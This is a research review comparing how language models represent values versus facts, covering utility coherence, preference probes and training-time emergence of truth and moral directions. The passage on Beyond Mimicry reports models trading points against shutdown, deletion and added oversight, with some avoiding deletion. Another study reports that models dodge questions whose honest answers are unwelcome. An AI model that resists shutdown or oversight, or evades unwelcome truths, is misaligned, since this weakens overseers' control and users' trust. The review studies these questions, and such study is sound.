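Many of the graphs in *Utility Engineering* plot the coherence of models' preferences against their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from history to medicine. A rising line in these graphs doesn't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more knowledge or better training. This is a serious limitation for comparing values with facts, because the graphs show that coherence and factual competence improve together across models, but not whether one improves faster or whether either depends on the other.

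A model also needs some general competence to take the test. If a small model can't follow the comparison and answers "A" to every question, averaging over both orders makes each of its preferences 50–50, the same as for a model that understands the options and finds them equally good.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that answers "A" whichever order the options come in is usually expressing indifference. GPT-4o always picked "A" when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities fit much better across many models. The example is convincing for GPT-4o, which plainly follows the question, but less so for the weakest models, where indifference and confusion would look alike. Those models make up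 the low end of each graph.

### Lotteries

A stronger test of utilities is whether they combine properly with probabilities. If a model values outcomes consistently, the utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o).

In a standard lottery, the prompt states the probability of each outcome, for example a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. Mazeika and colleagues measured the lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models.

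In an implicit lottery, the model has to supply the probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should match the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner if a Democrat wins. Suppose there are only two candidates, with utilities of 1.0 and 0.2, and the model assigns the first a 25 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so a model that gives the general outcome a utility of 0.9 is off by 0.5.

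Here too, more capable models made smaller errors. The correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68, so MMLU score accounts for a little under half of the variation in error. The implicit test is more demanding than the standard one because a model can't do well just by doing arithmetic on numbers in the prompt. But a large error could mean either that the model values the outcomes inconsistently or that it has a poor idea of who is likely to win, so an improvement with scale could come entirely from better knowledge of politics.

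More capable models may also be better at applying any utilities, whether their own or someone else's. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gave six chat models of roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters explicit utilities to use in their decisions. Even when prompted to reason step by step or given examples, the smaller models misapplied the utilities on 15 to 50 per cent of items. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning cut these errors several-fold, but it helped the larger models less because prompting already worked better for them. Before fine-tuning, the models' probability estimates also changed by more than sampling noise when the prompt mentioned the payoffs. A model could therefore fail a lottery test because its beliefs shifted with the payoffs rather than because its preferences were unstable.

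### Do models converge on the same preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared models by computing the cosine similarity between each pair of models' 500 utilities. More capable models had more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence. They suggest this happens because the models are pretrained on overlapping text.

Noise could produce some of this apparent convergence. The correlation between two noisy measurements equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.9 at every model size. If each small model's utilities have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.45. If each large model's utilities have a reliability of 0.95, it is about 0.86. The large models would then appear to have converged even though the true correlation was the same.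 The explanation that pretraining causes the convergence is also untested, because the models listed for most of the experiments are all chat models, and their developers may have post-trained them towards similar behaviour.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and found that how much the models' preferences agreed depended on the kind of choice. The median rank correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 when they chose which of two questions to answer, but only 0.5 to 0.6 when they chose between professional tasks from different industries. On these tasks, weak models agreed more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones. Weak models therefore shared some preferences of their own, which random noise alone wouldn't produce.

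### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *Utility Engineering*, models choose between outcomes, such as getting a kayak, but their choices have no consequences. Wang and colleagues therefore made models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors. In another, it picked one of two questions and answered it. In a third, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work on it.

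Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means that models would choose an otherwise identical question over such a question about 86 per cent of the time.

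As in *Utility Engineering*, preferences were stronger and formed fewer cycles in more capable models. This replication is useful because it uses new materials and choices that lead to real work, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the horizontal axis, which still measures capability rather than number of parameters. Wang and colleagues replaced MMLU, on which many current models score near the maximum, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure of capability.

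### Stricter tests of coherence

Utilities can fit a fixed set of choices well and still fail when the options change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, giving a seven-step ladder from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders after human review and an audit by another model. They then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, making each comparison 20 times.

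If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when each is compared with the same alternative. For example, a model that picks step four 50 per cent of the time and step five, the better version, 48 per cent fails for that ladder and alternative. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed for each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from smallest to largest.

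| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model did best in both columns, and reasoning helped more than size did. Two much smaller open models, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 58.2 and 60.0 per cent without reasoning, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge with scale. They add that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

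When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders. The model didn't apply that order consistently when it compared the steps with other outcomes. Consistency also varied by topic. Among models that weren't reasoning, the pass rate was 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species and 38 per cent for personal freedom, a subject on which people disagree much more.

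But the pass rate doesn't measure only coherence. A model that always chose the ladder's outcome, however weak the version, would get a perfect score because its results would never fall from one step to the next. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which passed in 76 to 80 per cent of cases but whose choices changed little from step to step. A second test measured whether a model's choices followed the steps to a statistically reliable degree. Claude's did in only 58 to 64 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 Nano's did in 86 per cent without reasoning, though with many small reversals, and Nano had the lowest pass rate in its family. The results are good evidence against a simple rise with size, but they can't be used to rank models reliably by coherence.

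In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested models' preferences about things that might matter to an AI system. A model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one version, choosing 2 was rewarded with free time. A model that weighs the penalty against the points should switch away from 3 as the penalty becomes more severe.

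Eight models were each tested on six kinds of stakes. Of the 48 combinations, only 5 (10.4 per cent) showed a clear and orderly trade-off, while 26 showed none. Three of the five involved deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the points until the deletion score reached about 5 and then stopped.

A model that shows "no trade-off" may still have a preference. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, so a model that picks 3 every time is following its instructions consistently. The criteria are also strict. GPT-4o's choices changed by up to 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities grew, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady. Whether newer models responded more consistently depended on the model family. GPT-4o responded to all six kinds of stakes and its successor GPT-5 to three, whereas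 Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to none and Gemini 2.5 Pro to all six.

### The utility–behaviour gap

A ranking of outcomes matters more if it affects what a model does, and Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that it does. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But the models were still choosing between outcomes, even though they weren't given a list of options.

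Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first used seven chat models' choices to estimate their utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The choices were highly coherent. The estimated utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and accuracy was at least 0.889 for every combination of model and outcome type.

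The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who didn't see the outcomes, compared the two versions. The same procedure tested three other changes to the prompt.

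| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or one ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' preferences made no detectable difference to their work. The second row rules out the explanation that they were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't detect better work. Small differences in utility don't explain the result either, because pairs with a larger gap showed no larger effect. The models wrote no better when the prompt offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when it had nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays also made no difference.

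The last row shows that the models wrote worse when the prize would fund a harmful cause, so they did process what it would fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the result may reflect that training rather than how the models rank outcomes.

This utility–behaviour gap is strong evidence that preferences can be coherent without acting as motives. Preferences can still affect behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, they determined which task a model did, and the writing experiment shows only that they didn't determine how well a model did an assigned task. Similarly, a person can prefer one charity to another and do equally good work for both. Zhou and Ackerman didn't compare different sizes of one model, so it is unknown whether the gap narrows with scale.

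### Judgements made on a person's behalf

Another criticism concerns the numbers themselves. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that act for a user. They gave six models a description of what a person wants and asked for dollar values for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked either for the most the person would pay for an item or for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

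The answers to the two kinds of question should agree. If a person would pay up to $300 for one room and $380 for another, and both cost the same, the second room's price could rise by $80 before the person became indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues looked for the single set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers, and found large disagreements that remained after averaging over repeated answers. The largest were between answers to the two different kinds of question.

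This finding is only limited evidence about a model's own preferences. The models were estimating what someone else would pay, so their answers test their understanding of another person. The test also measures amounts rather than order. A model that answers $30 instead of $80 still ranks the second room higher, and it could rank every room without any cycles. The results are therefore compatible with the low rates of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found.

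Ford and colleagues show that the form of a question can change how much better one outcome measures than another, even when the order stays the same. This finding is more relevant to claims that depend on the size of a utility. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a figure that requires utilities to measure how much better one outcome is than another. Ford and colleagues didn't test the method behind this figure.

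### Whose preferences does a probe read?

A probe that predicts a model's choices might detect how much the model itself favours an outcome, or it might detect what the model knows about people, since nearly everyone would rather cure a disease than suffer an asteroid impact. Coherent choices don't show which, because a model can also produce coherent preferences for someone else. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and computed utilities for each of them. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, so it would be wrong to treat all of these preferences as the model's own.

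Models can also copy human choices when they have no reason to. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models tended to choose a safe payment when it came in the currency that people had chosen, even though that choice gave no evidence of which currency people preferred. The effect was almost as large as when people did have a preference (0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.82). It shrank as following the human choice became more costly.

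Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, including mathematics problems, creative writing and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. They tested the probe on tasks it had never seen, not just on new pairs of familiar tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and fell to 0.83 and 0.87 when they also held out a whole topic. Both probes did better than one trained on activations from a separate model that only encodes the content of a text.

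Gilg and colleagues then changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. When they told a model in the prompt that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). They also told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored responses to harmful requests 4.52 points below responses to harmless ones in Gemma's normal role, but 1.15 points above them in the evil role. The probe on the text-encoding model scored responses to harmful requests lower in both roles.

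A fixed record of what people generally like wouldn't reverse in this way, so the probe must detect something that depends on the role the model is playing. The model may have preferences of its own in that role, or it may only represent what its current character would want. These possibilities are very hard to separate for the default assistant, because its preferences may be nothing more than what the model predicts a helpful assistant would choose.

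The direction also affected choices in Gemma. When it was added to the activations for one task and subtracted from those for the other, the probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on the sign. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points. The later experiment steered at layer 23, whereas the earlier probe came from layer 31, where it predicted preferences best. The best layer for predicting preferences is therefore not necessarily the best layer for changing choices.

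Steering produced no comparable change in the larger Qwen model's choices, and the evil role reduced the difference between harmful and harmless responses without reversing it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may combine different characters' preferences in one representation, while larger models keep them separate. If so, a single preference direction would matter less in larger models. But the two models also differ in family and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

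The same probe separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. The average scores differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Prompting Gemma to be a compulsive liar reversed the difference to −1.84. This fits Lu, Song and Wang's idea that judgements of goodness and truth share a core. However, the text-encoding model separated true from false about as well under normal prompts, so the overlap isn't specific to a model that makes the choices.

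Nobody has yet tested, across a family of models, whether a probe predicts a model's answer about what it would choose or its answer about what most people would choose. Researchers could ask each model both questions and check which answer the probe predicts when the two differ.

### Do base models have preferences?

The evidence on base models is thin. In the earlier write-up, a probe used activations from the base version of Gemma-3-27B to predict the chat version's preferences. On topics left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with those preferences, compared with 0.82 using the chat model's own activations and 0.35 using a small text-encoding model. Much of the information needed to predict the assistant's preferences therefore exists before post-training. The gap between the base and chat models was largest for mathematics, coding, and safety topics such as harmful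 requests, all of which developers emphasise in post-training.

This experiment doesn't show that the base model prefers anything, because the choices came from the chat model. The write-up gives two possible explanations. Pretraining may teach a model to represent what any character it is writing would value, and post-training may then reuse this for the assistant. Or the base model may represent only descriptive features that correlate with the assistant's preferences, such as whether a request is dangerous.

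Ajayi and colleagues measured the choices of the base version of GLM-4.5, a large Chinese open model. It passed their ladder test in 10.1 per cent of cases, compared with 79.5 per cent for the post-trained version without reasoning. These figures are not directly comparable because the two versions were scored differently. For the post-trained model, the researchers counted its answers, so neighbouring steps often tied, and a tie passes the test. For the base model, they used the probabilities it gave to each answer, which almost never tie, so a tiny dip counted as a failure. A smoothly rising curve fitted the base model's choices as well as it fitted the post-trained model's (0.964 against 0.957, where 1 is perfect), so the base model evidently responded to how good an outcome was. How much less coherent its preferences were will remain unclear until someone scores both versions in the same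 way.

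## Which is learned first in training, and why?

Moral words become readable from a model's activations very early in training, after about 2 billion tokens in the one model tracked closely. Truth seems to take longer, but that measurement comes from a different model and a different kind of test. Moral concepts range from early to late, depending on how clearly the wording signals them. These differences in wording explain the known order better than any general difference between values and facts.

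### Why predicting text could teach a model to track truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues explain how learning to predict text could by itself produce a truth direction. Under their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

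The check used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, 2.09 per cent were certainly false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, so finding one false mention raises the chance that another in the same article is false from about 2 per cent to about 4.

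This is a weak tendency, and the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, which is slightly different from whether the text is true. The killing in "nobody was killed" is labeled certainly false, although the sentence may well be true. The hypothesis is plausible for the web as a whole, which contains both encyclopedias and conspiracy sites, but the news articles are only weak evidence for it.

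Ravfogel and colleagues also calculate how much a model would gain from tracking truth. They consider texts made of two statements, which are both true with probability ρ and otherwise both filled in at random. The loss is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The calculation assumes that the model knows all the facts and that there are very many possible answers.

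A model that ignores whether the first statement was true should give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the answers. A model that tracks truth can give the correct answer a probability of 1 in true texts and spread its probability evenly in false ones. This saves log₂(1/ρ) bits on each true text and log₂(1/(1−ρ)) bits on each false one. The average saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

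H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1−ρ) log₂(1/(1−ρ)).

If half the texts are true, the model saves 1 bit per text. If 99 per cent are true, it saves 0.0145 bits on each true text and 6.64 bits on each false one, an average of about 0.08 bits per text. The saving is an upper limit for real text, because the calculation assumes that one false statement guarantees another. If the association were as weak as in the news articles, knowing whether one mention is false would save only about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another is. Small savings can add up over trillions of tokens, but training may reward tracking truth only weakly.

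### From a lookup to a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a one-layer transformer simple enough to take apart. Its texts have four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as France, Paris, Italy, Rome. In the simplest version every token has its own coordinate, so the effect of each parameter is visible. After training, the model does the following:

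1. From the subject, it looks up the expected attribute. For France, it adds Paris and subtracts France.
2. From the attribute, it looks up the matching subject. For Paris, it adds France and subtracts Paris.
3. It averages the two results and adds them to the activation.
4. It normalises the activation, which means dividing the whole list by its own length. Transformers do this routinely.

For "France, Paris", the two lookups sum to (Paris − France) + (France − Paris), which is zero. For "France, Rome", they sum to (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), in which no terms cancel.

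Suppose each of these four leftover entries has size 1. Averaging halves them, so together they add 4 × (1/2)² = 1 to the squared length of the false statement's activation. In both statements, the activation also has an entry of size 1 for the current token and another for its position, which together add 2. The activation's length is therefore √2 ≈ 1.41 for the true statement and √3 ≈ 1.73 for the false one. After normalisation, the position entry is 1/1.41 = 0.71 in the true statement and 1/1.73 = 0.58 in the false one. A linear probe that reads only this entry, with a cut-off at 0.64, classifies every statement correctly.

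Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because the leftovers of the two false statements cancel. The true pair and the false pair therefore share a midpoint, so no line can put both true points on one side and both false points on the other. The mismatch only adds length, which a weighted sum can't detect.

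Normalisation also makes the signal useful for prediction. When the first statement was true, dividing by a smaller length leaves larger scores for the next attribute, so the model assigns a higher probability to Rome after Italy.

A model should memorise facts first, because it can't compare a stated attribute with the expected one until it has learned the expected one. Ravfogel and colleagues found this order when they trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99 per cent of texts true. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of 128 texts. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model began to lower its confidence in memorised answers after false statements. The direction appeared later when a larger share of the texts was true. It still emerged when 99.9 per cent were true, but not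 when all of them were, as we would expect if the direction develops because tracking truth is useful.

Small transformers trained on real facts, such as where people worked, went through the same two phases. But the researchers had paired true statements only with true ones and false statements only with false ones, so this experiment shows that the process can happen in natural language, not that ordinary web text causes it. A test on Llama-3-8B gives some support for the idea that web text does cause it. After two false statements, the model's probability for the correct answer in a third was about 4.6 times lower than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again.

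### Truth in Pythia-6.9B

To study a realistic training run, Ravfogel and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They joined four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false, and trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of context. They also recorded how often the model completed the last statement correctly. The token counts below are calculated from Pythia's totals of 300 billion training tokens and 143,000 steps.

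| Training step | Tokens seen | Facts completed correctly | Truth probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6 billion | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 126 billion | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 83.5% | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 87.5% | 0.831 |

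Ravfogel and colleagues say the pattern resembles the two phases of the toy model, but the phases are hard to see. By step 20,000, factual recall had reached about three quarters of its final level, and the probe had made about three quarters of its eventual rise above chance. They suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts.

The probe's score may also rise partly because the model learns more facts. A probe can't detect that a context is false if the model hasn't learned the relevant facts, so its score would rise with factual knowledge even if the truth direction had formed by step 3,000. Testing each checkpoint only on facts it already completes correctly would separate this effect from changes in the truth direction itself. Small changes in the score mean little, since it fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 and then recovered.

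Experiments on Pythia gave no evidence that normalisation itself makes truth readable. The signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore suggests why a model might track truth and one way it could do so, but larger models probably do it differently.

### Four concepts in one training run

Reblitz-Richardson followed moral concepts much more closely, training the same kind of probe on four sets of paired sentences across the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. Onset here means the point at which average probe accuracy reached 0.70.

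| Concept | Example of a contrast | Lexical floor | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 |
| Moral meaning from context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
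| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 |

The onsets follow the order of the lexical floors exactly, so the more a classifier can learn from the words alone, the sooner the probe succeeds. Four concepts would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. Accuracy for moral words and sentiment jumped soon after training began and then levelled off, while accuracy for moral meaning from context and for syntax climbed over several thousand steps.

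The onsets of the two moral tasks are 4,000 steps apart, although the tasks concern the same subject and use the same model and probe. If models learned values on a separate timetable, the value concepts should appear close together. The value concept that most closely matches a non-value concept is moral meaning from context, which matches syntax. Their floors differ by only 0.04, and their onsets and final accuracies are almost the same. This is good evidence for the word-cue explanation. But a low floor usually also means that the model has to combine several words, so the effects of word cues and difficulty are hard to separate with only four tasks.

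The probe's score at the onset for moral words was also modest. At step 1,000 it scored 0.760, while a classifier that only counts words scored 0.86. The model had started to separate one group of words from another, but its activations still predicted the labels less well than the words themselves did. Even before training, the probe averaged 0.586, probably because an untrained network gives each word its own random list of numbers, which a probe can partly use to recognise words.

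A different definition of onset would change the order. If a probe had to beat its lexical floor by 0.10, syntax would qualify by step 6,000 at the latest. The probe for moral words would need an accuracy of 0.96, which it barely reached by step 36,000. This definition puts tasks with a floor close to 1 at a disadvantage, just as a single threshold for all tasks does to those with low floors.

The syntax result may partly reflect the method, since averaging activations over a whole sentence loses much of the information about word order. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared plateau near 0.77 could be a limit of this kind of probe rather than of the model, and suggests repeating the test on models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

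Probes for the six moral foundations all reached a perfect score at their best layer by step 3,000. With 16 test sentences per foundation, the differences in timing were within sampling error. In the finished OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that probes could detect all six at the first layer, where the model has combined little information across words. This is another sign that the probes rely mostly on vocabulary.

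### Moral meaning without moral words

The sentences about protecting or humiliating a brother belong to a set of 200 pairs. The pairs are of four kinds, in which whether an act is good depends on the motive, the person it affects, the consequence, or the role someone plays. To test whether the probe had learned more than particular words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no telltale words with them. In the finished model, the probe scored 0.848 on average in these tests, compared with 0.598 for a classifier that counts words. It still scored 0.81 on the kind where word counts help least, in which a judge might accept a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one.

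This ability also appeared early. Transfer was 0.55 in the untrained model, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and it levelled off near 0.82 by step 9,000. It had passed 0.70 by step 3,000, which is 2,000 steps before the onset in the table, so the timing depends on the measure as well as the concept. Across four random splits of the data, the onset for moral meaning came at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, so its lead over syntax, which had its onset at step 6,000, isn't reliable.

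Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. But word counts are a weak baseline for transfer because they treat "safe" and "innocent" as unrelated. A language model represents both as positive words, so a probe for positive words could transfer from one to the other without using context. Averaged word vectors would be a stronger baseline because they also place similar words close together.

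Some of the pairs count against this simpler explanation. Giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger is the good act and giving it to a "wealthy" one is the bad act, so a probe for positive words should get these pairs backwards. Transfer was at least 0.80 for all four kinds of pair, including this one. The model probably does use some context, but the 25-point gap between the probe and the word counter overstates how much it uses.

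Since accuracy on moral words hardly changes after step 4,000, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise the activations could take before accuracy fell below 0.60. With each layer's activations rescaled to a standard size at every checkpoint, the average was almost flat, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. By this measure too, the representation of moral words had largely settled by step 4,000. Without rescaling, the average fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but this drop is not reliable evidence that the representation became more fragile, because the size of the activations distorts the measure. Activations are about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones, and the same noise disturbs small activations more.

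Explicit moral teaching doesn't seem necessary for learning these words. Reblitz-Richardson further trained the step-1,000 checkpoint on one of three collections. The best moral probes then scored 0.740 after training on fables and fairy tales, 0.750 after repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and 0.750 after Darwin's writing. However, a large effect was unlikely because each collection had at most half a million tokens, and the model had already been trained on 2 billion.

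### Comparing the two runs

Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2 1B both processed about 2.1 million tokens per step, so a given number of steps means about the same number of tokens in both. In OLMo, moral words passed the threshold after about 2 billion tokens, sentiment after 4 billion, moral meaning from context after 11 billion and syntax after 13 billion. Taken at face value, truth comes last, because the truth probe in Pythia passed an AUROC of 0.70 between 21 and 42 billion tokens.

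The gap is larger when both results use the same metric. If a probe's scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 0.70 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. Pythia reached that level between 84 and 126 billion tokens.

Even so, the comparison is weak. The models differ in size and training text, and the probes were given different tasks. In OLMo, the probes classified everyday sentences that each contained or lacked a moral or emotional cue. In Pythia, the probe classified a context made of specific facts, many of which the model hadn't yet learned. A probe for simpler statements, such as "Paris is in France", might have succeeded much earlier. Most importantly, nobody ran a truth probe on the OLMo checkpoints or a moral probe on the Pythia ones, so we can't tell from these results whether truth comes later than moral meaning when the wording provides equally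 few clues to each.

### Words come before combinations of words

The word-cue explanation fits research on how models learn language in general. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that models' predictions came closest to the overall frequencies of single tokens around step 1,000, and then to the statistics of sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) also found that models learn the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that, in a small version of GPT-2, which words came before mattered more at first than their order, but order later mattered more.

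A similar shift occurs inside the model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features in Pythia checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. One early feature detected the fragment "ans" in words such as "vans". Later features responded to groups of related words, such as nouns formed from verbs.

These findings explain why models separate "betrayed" from "greeted" so early in training. The two words appear in different contexts, and a model can learn this before it can work out what a whole sentence means. But no single word marks a statement such as "Denver is in Vietnam" as false. The explanation doesn't depend on morality, so a factual distinction marked by vocabulary, such as whether a sentence is about chemistry or football, should become readable just as early.

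### Facts arrive at different times

For facts, the frequency of the text matters too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each relation they looked for a single linear rule that turns the model's activation for a subject, s, into its activation for the matching object, o:

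o ≈ Ws + b.

They estimated the matrix W and the offset b from eight examples. To test the rule, they used it to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked is the rule's causality score. They also counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in the training text by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

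A relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appeared together. Once they had appeared together often enough, the score averaged above 0.9. The threshold was about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

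Models therefore learn different facts at different points in training. For OLMo-1B, where the threshold is 4,000 co-occurrences, a subject and object that appear together once every million tokens would reach it after 4 billion tokens, while a pair that appears once every 100 million tokens would need 400 billion. A researcher would conclude that models learn facts early if they tested capitals of large countries, but late if they tested obscure biographies.

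Merullo and colleagues measured recall, not whether a model marks statements as true. But if recall has to come first, as in the toy model, frequency also limits how early a model can represent a particular statement as true. The link between frequency and a linear rule isn't strict. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84 per cent of the time, although the two names had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the linear rule had a causality score of 44 per cent. The study also left out non-factual relations, so nobody knows whether associations between acts and moral verdicts have similar thresholds.

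### Truth, toxicity and stereotypes in the same run

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) comes closest to directly comparing facts and values within one training run. Qian, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four probes separated true answers from false ones, toxic statements about minority groups from harmless ones, stereotypes from other statements, and privacy violations from acceptable uses of information. A fifth detected sentences in which some letters had randomly changed case.

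Qian and colleagues found that on all five tasks, probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and was highest in the middle layers. The curves for truth and values showed no visible difference in timing. This is weak evidence about how models learn facts and values, because the probe for letter case, which has nothing to do with either, followed the same pattern. Qian and colleagues also don't report when each rise began or how accurate a probe could be from word choice alone.

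The checkpoints are also too far apart to settle the order. In a separate analysis, the researchers measured how much information the activations held about the text and about its label. The first public checkpoint came after the initial rise, so they had to repeat the start of training and save more checkpoints. If moral words become readable after 2 billion tokens, as they did in OLMo, the change could easily fall between widely spaced checkpoints.

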